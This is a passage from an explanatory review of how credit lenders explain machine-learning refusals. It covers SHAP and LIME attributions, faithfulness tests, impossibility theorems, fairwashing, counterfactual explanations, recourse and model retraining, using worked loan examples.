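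Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice on simulated refusals by a boosted-tree model. They compared each refused applicant with people who had narrowly passed, first using a random sample of them and then those most similar to the applicant. The top reason changed for 32 per cent of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only 7 per cent, so the choice of comparison group affected the top reason more than the model's errors did.

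In the most extreme case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and used 53 per cent of the available credit. The random group had fewer overdue accounts but the same average utilisation as the applicant, so overdue payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had also been overdue, but their utilisation averaged 27 per cent, so revolving credit became the main reason.

#### Grouping the features

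Credit models often contain several versions of the same fact, such as inquiries in the past month and in the past six months. Nair and colleagues show that one fact can therefore take several places in a list of reasons. For one refused applicant in their simulated data, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31, 29 and 17 per cent of the gap, and age of credit for 27 per cent. A list of the top four features would have given three places to overdue debt. Treated as one feature, overdue debt accounted for 76 per cent and left room on the list for other reasons.

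Upstart calculates a SHAP value for each feature, then sums the values within predefined groups. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the group treated as one player. Suppose a model subtracts 60 points only if utilisation, six-month inquiries and twelve-month inquiries are all high. Each feature gets 20 points, so the two inquiry features total 40 and inquiries become the top reason. If the inquiry features are treated as one player, inquiries and utilisation get 30 points each and tie. Summing can therefore rank a factor higher merely because the modeller recorded it in more ways.

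#### Checking the direction and missing data

A large adverse attribution for "balances" does not show whether the balances were too high or too low. Upstart says it scores how well the applicant's data fit a statement such as "balances too high" and chooses another statement if the fit is poor.

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows why some check is necessary. The applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years, but the age of the file counted against them in the first comparison because the researchers had deliberately made young files less risky at high utilisation. A standard phrase such as "credit history too short" would have been plainly wrong.

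Nair et al. and McBurnett et al. would prevent such cases by constraining the model so that, for example, more inquiries can never lower the predicted risk. The modeller then decides in advance which way an input can move the prediction, and this affects the scores as well as the letters.

Reasons based on missing data need their own wording. If an applicant left out information about savings and this hurt the score, Upstart's notice cites a "lack of information regarding current savings and investments", since naming savings alone could suggest that they were too small. A lender might instead fill the gap with the average figure before scoring. If the attribution method then compares the applicant with an average one, savings would get an attribution of about zero and drop off the list of reasons.

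#### Writing the phrases and cutting the list

The lender then matches each group to a phrase, usually from a table of reason codes. Upstart planned to have a language model draft new phrases by the end of 2024, with a person reviewing them. The group's total doesn't determine the phrase. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, a large attribution to revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant told that the limit is low might ask for a higher one instead of paying down debt.

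Finally, the lender keeps the top four or five reasons. How finely it has divided the groups affects which reasons it keeps. Zest AI's list of reasons has separate entries for "Recent Inquiries" and "Inquiries", so inquiries could take up two of the places in one letter.

Zest AI checks its reasons by replacing the features behind each reason with values from approved borrowers and scoring the applicant again. A reason passes if the score improves and the reason drops out of the top group. For "Recent Delinquencies", the company reports an average improvement of 28 per cent and a fall of 13 places. The check can confirm that the named features matter to the model, but reasons from a different baseline might also pass. It would also wrongly reject both of the third lender's reasons, because that applicant's score stays at 560 until both factors change.

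## Faithfulness: whether an attribution is true of the model

Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored, and the CJEU requires an account of the principles "actually applied". Neither prescribes a way to check. If the lender used a scorecard, anyone who has the points table can compare it with the reasons in the lender's letter. A model made of 500 trees has no list of true reasons to compare them with, so researchers test attributions indirectly, by looking at what the model does.

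### Two tests for a list of reasons

A perturbation test changes the factors that the notice names and measures how far the score moves. If those factors mattered, changing them should move the score further than changing factors picked at random. Suppose the lender in the loan example also records time at the current address, which its formula does not use. Moving the applicant's utilisation from 80 per cent to the average of 40 per cent raises the score by 40 points. Moving a randomly chosen factor to its average raises the score by a mean of 22 points, because the gains are 40 for utilisation, 28 for history, 20 for inquiries and 0 for the address. A notice that names utilisation therefore passes the test, but one that names the address does not.

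A nearest-neighbour test finds applicants who match the refused person on the named factors and counts how many of them the model approves. Suppose the letter names only utilisation and inquiries. If someone with the same 80 per cent utilisation and four inquiries, but 20 years of credit history, scores 620 and gets the loan, the letter has left out something important.

Either test can give the wrong answer. If card balance rises and falls exactly with utilisation, applicants with the same balance also have the same utilisation, and the lender will refuse many of them. Balance can then pass the neighbour test even though the model never uses it. A perturbation test catches this error, because changing the balance alone doesn't affect the model's output. But if a lender penalises either high utilisation or many inquiries, and an applicant has both, a perturbation test that changes one factor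 at a time wrongly rejects both reasons, as Zest AI's check would.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues applied both tests to tools that lenders can buy. FinRegLab ran the study with researchers at Stanford's business school, who knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

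The team trained credit models on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The team then treated 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10 per cent as refused, and asked for the four factors behind each refusal. Five companies supplied the factors, and the researchers added four open-source tools.

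Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools listed the factors with the largest adverse attributions. The other two ranked factors by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, so their reasons for refusal could include a factor that had helped the applicant.

| Model and source of the four factors | Matching applicants approved | Change in predicted default risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
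|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP, adverse factors only | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models: random factors | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP, adverse factors only | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression: random factors | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools that listed only adverse factors did far better than chance. The features they listed also changed the prediction more than those features' closest correlates did. LIME did barely better than chance. The two SHAP tools that ignored direction fell in between, with 15 and 24 per cent of matching applicants approved, so sorting the attributions without regard to direction lost much of the benefit of calculating them.

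For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test, so a lender could choose whichever test favours the tool it already has.

Even on the complex models, the best tool's four factors were enough to get only 15 per cent of the refused applicants approved. Some refused applicants were far from the threshold, and in a model with hundreds of features, any four account for little of the prediction. So a list can contain the right four factors and still leave most of the refusal unexplained.

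Because the study used real applicants, nobody knew the true principal reasons for any of them. Blattner and colleagues could compare the tools with one another and with chance, but they could not check whether the tools had named the right factors. The credit bureau had masked the names of some features, so the study did not test the step from features to reason codes. The models also had not been through the revisions a bank would make before using them.

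In Sudjianto and Burakov's later simulation, where the risk formula was known, the choice of comparison group affected the top reason more than the model's errors did. The FinRegLab tests would probably not detect that kind of change in the top reason. In the loan example, utilisation and length of history both move the score by more than the random average of 22 points, so either could pass the tests as the top reason.

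FinRegLab concluded in its policy paper *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that some techniques give reliable information about a model. It added that lenders, advocates and other interested parties were still debating whether this information was sufficient.

### When methods disagree

The same study measured how often two tools named the same factors for the same applicant. For the logistic regression, two SHAP tools that listed adverse factors shared an average of 2.4 of their four factors. For the complex models the figure was 1.8, and for two LIME tools it was 0.3. When the researchers grouped the features into broader categories, such as credit utilisation or loan balance, the SHAP tools' agreement on the complex models rose to about 2.3. Some of the disagreement was therefore about which version of a fact to name, and that disagreement would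 often disappear in a letter written in reason codes.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement and used the answers to measure whether two methods pick the same top features, put them in the same order and give them the same sign. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on text, images and tables of personal data. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

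Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. In the loan example, utilisation is the top reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and history is the top reason when the applicant is compared with narrowly approved ones. Both are correct. A lender can therefore run several methods and report the most convenient result without saying anything untrue.

### The impossibility theorem

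Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of models, an attribution can be no better than guessing as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Many people read attributions as such a guide.

They frame the question as a test. A user sees the attribution for one feature and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the applicant's value, for example whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. Call the user's guaranteed chance of being right under the one behaviour the specificity, and under the other the sensitivity. The theorem states that

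$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is already 1.

The result applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method treats each function on its own. The proof also assumes that some of the baseline group lies outside the small range of values in question, and that the possible models are flexible enough to follow either behaviour inside that range while taking a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

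The proof works because an attribution depends on how the model treats the baseline group, who may be nothing like the applicant. Suppose two lenders each deduct 80 points for 80 per cent utilisation. Nobody in their baseline group has utilisation between 75 and 85 per cent, and both lenders deduct 40 points from everyone in that group. The attribution to utilisation is therefore −40 at both lenders. Between 75 and 85 per cent, however, one lender deducts one more point for each additional percentage point, and the other deducts one fewer. An applicant who cuts utilisation from 80 to 76 per cent gains four points with the first lender and loses four with the second. Anyone can construct such a pair for any attribution by adjusting how the lenders treat people outside that range.

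This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one feature and a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope a quarter to half of the time. They then trained neural networks on standard datasets and moved each feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing about which direction raised the output. LIME and the plain slope could do better on simple tabular data. LIME probably did poorly in the credit study because, as Nair and colleagues noted, refused applicants may be far from approval.

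Their remedy is to test the model directly. Someone who wants to know how lower utilisation would change the model's output can rerun it with a lower value, as often as necessary.

The theorem undermines attributions as recourse much more than as lists of reasons in an adverse action notice. At both of the lenders above, utilisation lowered the applicant's score by 40 points compared with the baseline group, so "credit utilisation" would be an accurate principal reason. It would be a mistake to add that slightly lower utilisation would help, but many applicants will read the list as advice.

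### What an attribution reveals about other cases

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask the broader question of whether the recipient learns from an explanation anything about the model that the decision alone did not reveal.

They start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the applicant's score narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give this applicant that score. Learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other people, it can rule out some pattern of outputs:

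$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

Here $|_S$ means the outputs the models could give to the people in the sample. The requirement is very weak, because an explanation that excluded just one unlikely combination of outputs would meet it.

SHAP fails the test if the model could be any decision tree, however deep. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for people, real or composite, who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. The proof assumes continuous features, so nobody in a random sample shares a value exactly. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a tiny region of their own and give them any score, without changing the outputs that the SHAP values depend on. The same attributions are therefore compatible with every possible set of decisions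 about those people. Collecting more attributions doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

If a tree's depth is limited to $K$ questions, it has at most $2^K$ endpoints, so a tree with a limit of three can give at most eight different scores. Once the sample is large enough to use every endpoint, none is left to accommodate a change, and the attributions start to exclude some patterns.

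When a model adds up one function per feature, SHAP returns exactly what each feature contributed, minus its average contribution, so the attribution is completely faithful. But Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative if those functions can change arbitrarily sharply between nearby values. An applicant may learn, correctly, that utilisation of 80 per cent lowered their score by 40 points, yet be unable to conclude anything about how utilisation of 79 per cent would affect their next application.

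### Whether constrained credit models escape

Lenders don't use trees of unlimited depth. Pratama and Tseng's boosted model had 500 trees of up to eight questions each, which could in principle be rewritten as a single tree with no more than 4,000 questions on any path. The proof of uninformativeness therefore does not cover it. But a tree of that depth could have $2^{4000}$ endpoints, a number with more than 1,200 digits and far more than any sample of borrowers could reach, so the limit on depth does very little to make the attribution informative in practice.

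Credit data also differ from the data in the proof. The number of inquiries, for example, is a whole number, so many borrowers have exactly the same value. SHAP is informative for models whose output is constant within each cell of a fixed grid, which is roughly how a scorecard with bands works. But ten bands for each of 30 features make $10^{30}$ cells, so this guarantee is also weak.

The fixed directions that Nair and colleagues and McBurnett and colleagues recommend are a more useful constraint. They rule out a penalty like the one above, which shrinks as utilisation rises, so an applicant can rely on lower utilisation never lowering the score. A small reduction might still not raise the score, because the penalty might be the same everywhere from 75 to 85 per cent. The applicant learns the direction from the constraint, not from the attribution, so the lender would have to disclose the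 constraint. Günther and colleagues likewise point out that simplicity helps recipients only if they know about it. Neither the US notice nor the European rights expressly requires a lender to disclose such a constraint, though a bank supervisor could find out about it.

Correlated features can make attributions to individual features unfaithful, even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility proof for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributing the output to groups of features can avoid the problem. Credit models tend to have many such groups. Sudjianto and Burakov suggest grouping features before computing the attribution, which keeps the letter short and can also make the attribution more faithful.

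### When the provider wants a harmless explanation

All of this assumes that the lender wants its explanations to be true. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and shows that a model can discriminate against real people while its attributions point to innocuous features. This is possible because both methods run the model on artificial cases, such as SHAP's composite people. The model's behaviour on these cases can affect the attributions without affecting any real decision.

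Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. In the version that Aïvodji and colleagues described in 2019, the provider leaves its model unchanged and explains it with a simpler one that looks fairer. Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that someone can alter a model to change certain explanations of it almost arbitrarily while keeping its outputs on real data the same. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe this as proof that no axiomatic method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. That overstates the result, since Anders and colleagues also proposed modified methods that were harder to manipulate. Popoola and Sheppard's argument that nobody should treat a post hoc explanation as a certificate of fairness is better supported.

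These laboratory demonstrations do not show that any lender has done this. A lender that did would take a serious legal risk, and a supervisor could catch it without using attributions, by comparing approval rates for similar real applicants in different groups.

A company's ordinary discretion over an explanation's method, settings and baseline is harder to police. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer who explains a model to debug it with a company that explains a decision to someone who may sue over it. The developer gains nothing from a misleading explanation, but the company has an interest in an explanation that discourages a challenge. Since there is no agreed true explanation, the recipient can't show that a different method, setting or baseline was the right one. The paper concludes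 that such explanations cannot deliver the transparency the law is meant to secure when the parties' interests conflict.

A lender tired of complaints about how it calculates utilisation could compare the applicant in the loan example with people it narrowly approved, which would make length of history the top reason. The letter would be accurate, and Regulation B's commentary expressly accepts the method, but the applicant would have less reason to look for the mistake in the utilisation figure. The strongest protection is for the lender to commit to a method before it makes any decisions and let an outsider check that it kept to it.

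### Matching methods to legal duties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods suit which parts of the AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, brevity and the absence of false reasons. They then decided which properties each part of the Act requires, and combined the ratings and requirements into a score between 0 and 1. For the individual right to an explanation in Article 86, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, scored 0.68.

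The ranking is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. Sovrano and colleagues did not run the methods on any model. ChatGPT proposed the initial marks, and the team changed every one after reviewing the literature. The marks only compare the ten methods with each other, so SHAP's 5 out of 5 for avoiding false reasons does not mean that it never gives one. The version of SHAP that preserves correlations, for example, can credit a feature that the model ignores. SHAP also got 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the work by Slack and colleagues. The exercise is most useful as a checklist of questions to ask about a method, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

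*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check advice before relying on it. The researchers found that each area requires explanations to have different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The methods fall short mainly on correctness, and because they don't estimate how confident one can be in an explanation.

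The research literature gives lenders little help with either. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In a spot check of 25 answers, its answers matched the researchers' 88 per cent of the time. While 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent included a study with users.

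Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, in 16 varieties. More than half chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Almost a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 44 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 9 per cent were trying to comply with regulations, so lenders' compliance teams may be more careful. Three-quarters of the respondents still found the methods at least moderately helpful, mostly for work such as understanding data and debugging, where a wrong explanation does less harm than in a refusal letter.

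### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the informativeness theorem, proposes a partial remedy. Providers would attach a short statement to each explanation, saying how far it holds and which conclusions the recipient can draw. To write it, the provider would first prove something about the model's behavior near the applicant's data, such as the range of values over which the explanation stays roughly the same, and then put the result into ordinary language. Under the theorem, this extra fact about the model is what makes the explanation informative.

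Their card for SHAP, which they illustrate with a medical diagnosis, shows several SHAP explanations so that the reader can see how stable the values are. It also indicates whether the values have any clear connection with the prediction, which they lose when features interact strongly. (Their card for loans uses a counterfactual.)

A SHAP card for the refused loan might read: "Your credit utilisation lowered your score by 40 points compared with our average applicant. For anyone with utilisation between 70 and 90 per cent, the reduction is between 30 and 50 points, whatever their other details." For the lender that subtracts 60 points only when utilisation and inquiries are both high, the card would need a warning that the 30 points attributed to utilisation disappear if the applicant has one fewer inquiry, which is more useful to the applicant than the 30-point figure.

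A card shifts the work of interpretation from the applicant to the lender, who knows the model better. It also makes a specific claim that anyone with access to the model can check, by testing whether the figure stays between 30 and 50. The claim has to be provable, though, which is much easier for one small decision tree than for 500 large ones. Günther and colleagues used a single tree for their loan card. No law requires cards, and a lender that doesn't want to reveal that its explanations are unstable has little reason to provide one.

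### Accurate enough for a notice

Lenders have a good answer to much of this criticism. A US notice only has to list the principal factors. It doesn't have to predict what the model would do with other applicants (the subject of the informativeness theorem) or what a small change would achieve (the subject of the impossibility theorem). For a fixed model and a stated baseline, a SHAP value is well defined, and software can calculate it exactly for trees. If the lender also constrains the direction of each input's effect, groups related features, lists only adverse factors and uses perturbation and neighbour tests to confirm that those factors matter, the list is probably as accurate as Regulation B requires. The SHAP tools that listed only adverse factors beat random selection on both tests, for simple and complex models.

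The defence is weaker in Europe, where the CJEU wants people to understand a decision well enough to contest it, and a ranking of factors seldom allows that. It also covers only lenders that validate their explanation methods. Blattner and colleagues (2023) pointed to a footnote in the CFPB's 2022 circular reminding lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a complex model. The footnote did not specify how, and the CFPB has since withdrawn the circular.

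## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

Unlike a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation shows what would have got the loan approved. This is the form that the CJEU suggested. For example, it might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough.

### Finding the nearest approved applicant

The method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 searches for a hypothetical applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. For a lender with a cut-off of 600, the problem is

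$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 600$$

where $x$ is the real applicant's data, $x'$ is the hypothetical applicant's, $f$ is the score and $d$ measures the distance between the two. To solve it for a neural network, Wachter and colleagues combine the goal and the condition:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises a hypothetical applicant who misses that score, and the second penalises one who differs a lot from the real applicant. The software solves the problem repeatedly, each time with a larger $\lambda$, until the hypothetical applicant's score is close enough to $y'$. This is much like training a model, except that the software adjusts the applicant's data instead of the model's weights.

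The distance has to put percentages, years and inquiries on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median value:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, so they are short enough to put in a letter. Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With plain squared distance, the explanations gave fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's explanation included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. The MAD version left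 earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For the Black students, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the model used race.

That network had 941 weights, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone could usefully explain even a model this small to a layperson. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, who can understand it without knowing anything about the weights. It also lets the lender keep most of its model secret. The lender's software still needs to run the model many times to find a counterfactual, so the "black box" in the paper's title is closed only to the applicant.

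### Several true answers for one applicant

The applicant in the loan example scored 552 and was 48 points short. Suppose the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 20 percentage points for utilisation, 4 years for history and 1 for inquiries.

| Change | Score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 80% to 32% | 600 | Approved | 2.4 |
| History from 3 years to 15 | 600 | Approved | 3.0 |
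| No inquiries, and utilisation at 72% | 600 | Approved | 4.4 |
| No inquiries | 592 | Refused | – |

The lender could truthfully send any of the first three, or many combinations of them. The method picks utilisation because it has the smallest distance. But if lengths of history varied more among the lender's customers, with a MAD of 6 years, the distance for history would be 2.0. The applicant's "nearest" route to approval would then be waiting twelve years, although nothing about the applicant or the model had changed.

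The last row shows how a counterfactual differs from a principal reason. The lender may properly list recent inquiries in a US notice because they took points off, but the applicant would have been refused even without them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that principal reasons are meant to show people what counted against them, and counterfactuals how to do better next time. Someone who receives only the counterfactual about utilisation might never learn that their inquiries mattered.

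Barocas and colleagues also worry about who picks the counterfactual. To pick the most useful one, the lender would have to know whether the applicant has savings, expects a raise or needs the money this month, and finding out would intrude on the applicant's privacy. The lender could instead pick one that suits its own business. A bank that sells debt-consolidation loans, for instance, would benefit from giving advice about card debt.

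Sending several counterfactuals would let the applicant choose among them, but it would also reveal most of the model. From the three approvals in the table, anyone can work out that a year of history counts as much as four percentage points of utilisation and an inquiry as much as ten, which is the whole formula except for its constant and scale.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same one, so even a long list would normally contain only that kind. One of the neglected kinds identifies a part of the application that the refusal depended on, so that any change to it would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant has no such explanation, because the application would also have been refused at 79 per cent utilisation. Amgoud and Cooper prove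 that no method can supply this kind of explanation in every case.

### Changing an input and changing one's circumstances

The calculation changes utilisation to 32 per cent and keeps everything else the same, which the applicant may be unable to do. Suppose the applicant owes $8,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000. A new card with a limit of $15,000 would bring utilisation down to 32 per cent. But applying for it would add a fifth inquiry, so the score would be 590 and the lender would refuse again.

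Waiting can also help the applicant. If the lender counts only inquiries from the past two years, an applicant who doesn't apply for credit for two years will have five years of history and no inquiries. The score will then be 660 − 80 + 20 = 600, which is enough for approval even if the applicant hasn't paid off any debt.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that a counterfactual can overstate the change a person needs to make if it ignores causal links between factors. In its example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, with the other figure unchanged. But if people in this applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000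 to the balance and brings the total to $225,000, so the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual is two and a half times as large as necessary.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to change the decision only if those features don't affect any others. They propose searching over actions instead of inputs, looking for the easiest action that leads to approval once its effects on all the other features are included. This requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which lenders rarely have. Wachter and colleagues left causes out deliberately, partly because such models are hard to build and partly because counterfactuals can also help people spot errors in their data, where one wrong entry need not affect the others.

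Some people can't change anything that would reverse the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that everyone has a route to approval under a linear model if it uses at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit. The paper also constructs a model in which a single fixed characteristic outweighs everything a person could do. Suppose the lender in the loan example also took off 90 points for a past bankruptcy. An applicant with a past bankruptcy, three years of history, no card debt and no inquiries would score 582 and could only wait. A lender can check for such cases before it uses a model, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes research that builds recourse into the model's training.

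### Three assumptions about the advice

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine an applicant whose bank advises raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant plans to save the money over two years, which makes sense only on certain assumptions:

- **Monotonicity:** a balance above $14,000 will also be enough.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice will still work when the applicant is two years older and other details have changed.
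- **Stability around the input:** the same advice works for people in a similar position.

All three are reasonable for the loan formula. Reducing utilisation below 32 per cent raises the score further, a longer history can only raise it, and a cut of 48 percentage points is enough for anyone who scores at least 552 and has that much utilisation to cut.

A model made of many trees can have a jagged boundary between approval and refusal, and then any of the assumptions can fail. The model might approve applicants with utilisation between 20 and 32 per cent but refuse some below 20, so an applicant who pays off everything could be refused while one who stops at 32 is approved. It might approve someone with 32 per cent utilisation and three years of history but refuse the same person with four. Or a colleague with 79 per cent utilisation might make the same cut and be refused, because the approved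 region near 32 per cent is narrow. Günther and colleagues show the first failure in a random forest that predicted people's incomes, where working more hours than the counterfactual suggested moved the person back into the predicted low-income group.

Banks may well avoid such models, but the applicant can't tell whether they have. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual alone, much like a SHAP value, reveals nothing about other cases if the model could be any continuous function. It becomes informative once the provider also specifies a region around the counterfactual, or around the applicant, in which the advice holds.

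#### An explanation card for a refused loan

Their loan card supplies this region. They trained a single decision tree on German credit data and wrote a card for an applicant without savings, who could get a loan by opening a savings account and putting at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that:

- the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account;
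- housing and other loans make no difference;
- a change of job or in the number of dependants might make the advice fail;
- the same advice applies to applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

The warning about checking accounts is the most useful part, because someone who has just been told to start saving might easily open one without realizing that this could lead the bank to refuse the loan. The warning might also prompt the bank to ask why its model treats checking accounts this way.

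A card for the refused applicant in the loan example could read: "We will approve you if your utilisation is 32 per cent or less, provided you have at least three years of history and no more than four recent inquiries. For each extra inquiry, your utilisation must be 10 percentage points lower." This would have warned the applicant against opening the new card.

For a model with 500 trees, the region may be too small to help anyone, but the card would at least show that. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real applicants.

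### The cost of finding the nearest counterfactual

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how much computation counterfactuals need. They can be computed efficiently for single decision trees, simple linear classifiers and models with constrained directions. Computing them is NP-hard for sums of trees and for common neural networks. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the model, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

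Even a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard to find in the worst case. For models with yes-or-no inputs, Artelt and colleagues prove that, if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. They measure a result by the quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the size of the change with the score's distance from its target.

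This should worry lenders less than it might seem, because the theorems concern the hardest possible models and the question remains largely open for continuous inputs such as income. Useful advice also involves changing only a few things. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can try them all. For tree models, lenders can also use search methods that find a valid counterfactual, though not necessarily the nearest one. Running the model once on the changed application confirms that the advice would work today, so the remaining risk is that the applicant does more than necessary.

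### When the lender retrains its model

The lender may be using a different model by the time the applicant has paid down the debt. Equally accurate models trained on the same data can decide differently about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A common remedy is to give "robust" advice, meaning a change big enough that most plausible replacement models would also approve the applicant. For example, the lender might advise cutting credit utilisation to 20 per cent instead of 32.

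Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested advice on what rejected applicants should change to be approved, using 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. In each run they trained a model on half the data, generated advice for the people it rejected and assumed that everyone followed it exactly. They then trained replacement models on the other half and counted how many of these people the new models would approve. On most datasets, advice that more often led to approval by the new models also moved people towards the most common profiles among approved applicants, which usually reflect how the majority lives. It also tended to widen the gap between demographic groups in how much they had to change. Some methods kept increasing the changes required after the advice had already become as reliable as it could be.

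Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the burden by training several replacement models and choosing one that honours past advice. If a randomly chosen replacement would approve the applicant with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent replacements would do so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$ and five models, this is about 97 per cent. The formula overstates the benefit, because the lender must use one model for everyone, and the model that suits this applicant may not suit another. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models still raised the share of advice that held, mostly where that share had been moderate. Lenders commonly train many candidate models anyway, so the method adds little work. But other lenders have made no such commitment, and robust advice is more likely to work with them too.

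Advice can also stop working when many applicants follow it. Suppose many refused applicants cut their utilisation by moving card debt to private loans from relatives, which credit bureaus don't see. They are no more likely to repay than before, so low utilisation becomes a weaker sign of a good borrower. When the lender retrains its model, it might halve the penalty for utilisation and lower the constant from 660 to 640, which keeps the average applicant's score at 640. The applicant who cut utilisation to 32 per cent would now score 640 − 16 + 12 − 40 = 596 and be refused again.

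*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows when advice can fail after the model is refitted on data from people who followed it. The main danger is advice to change something that is a sign of the outcome but not a cause. In simulations based on college admissions data, the researchers refitted the model on data of which a third came from people who had followed its advice. The acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80 per cent, both for ordinary counterfactuals and for the causal method of Karimi and colleagues, which also aims only at changing the prediction. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier, so the drop doesn't show how badly such advice usually fails.

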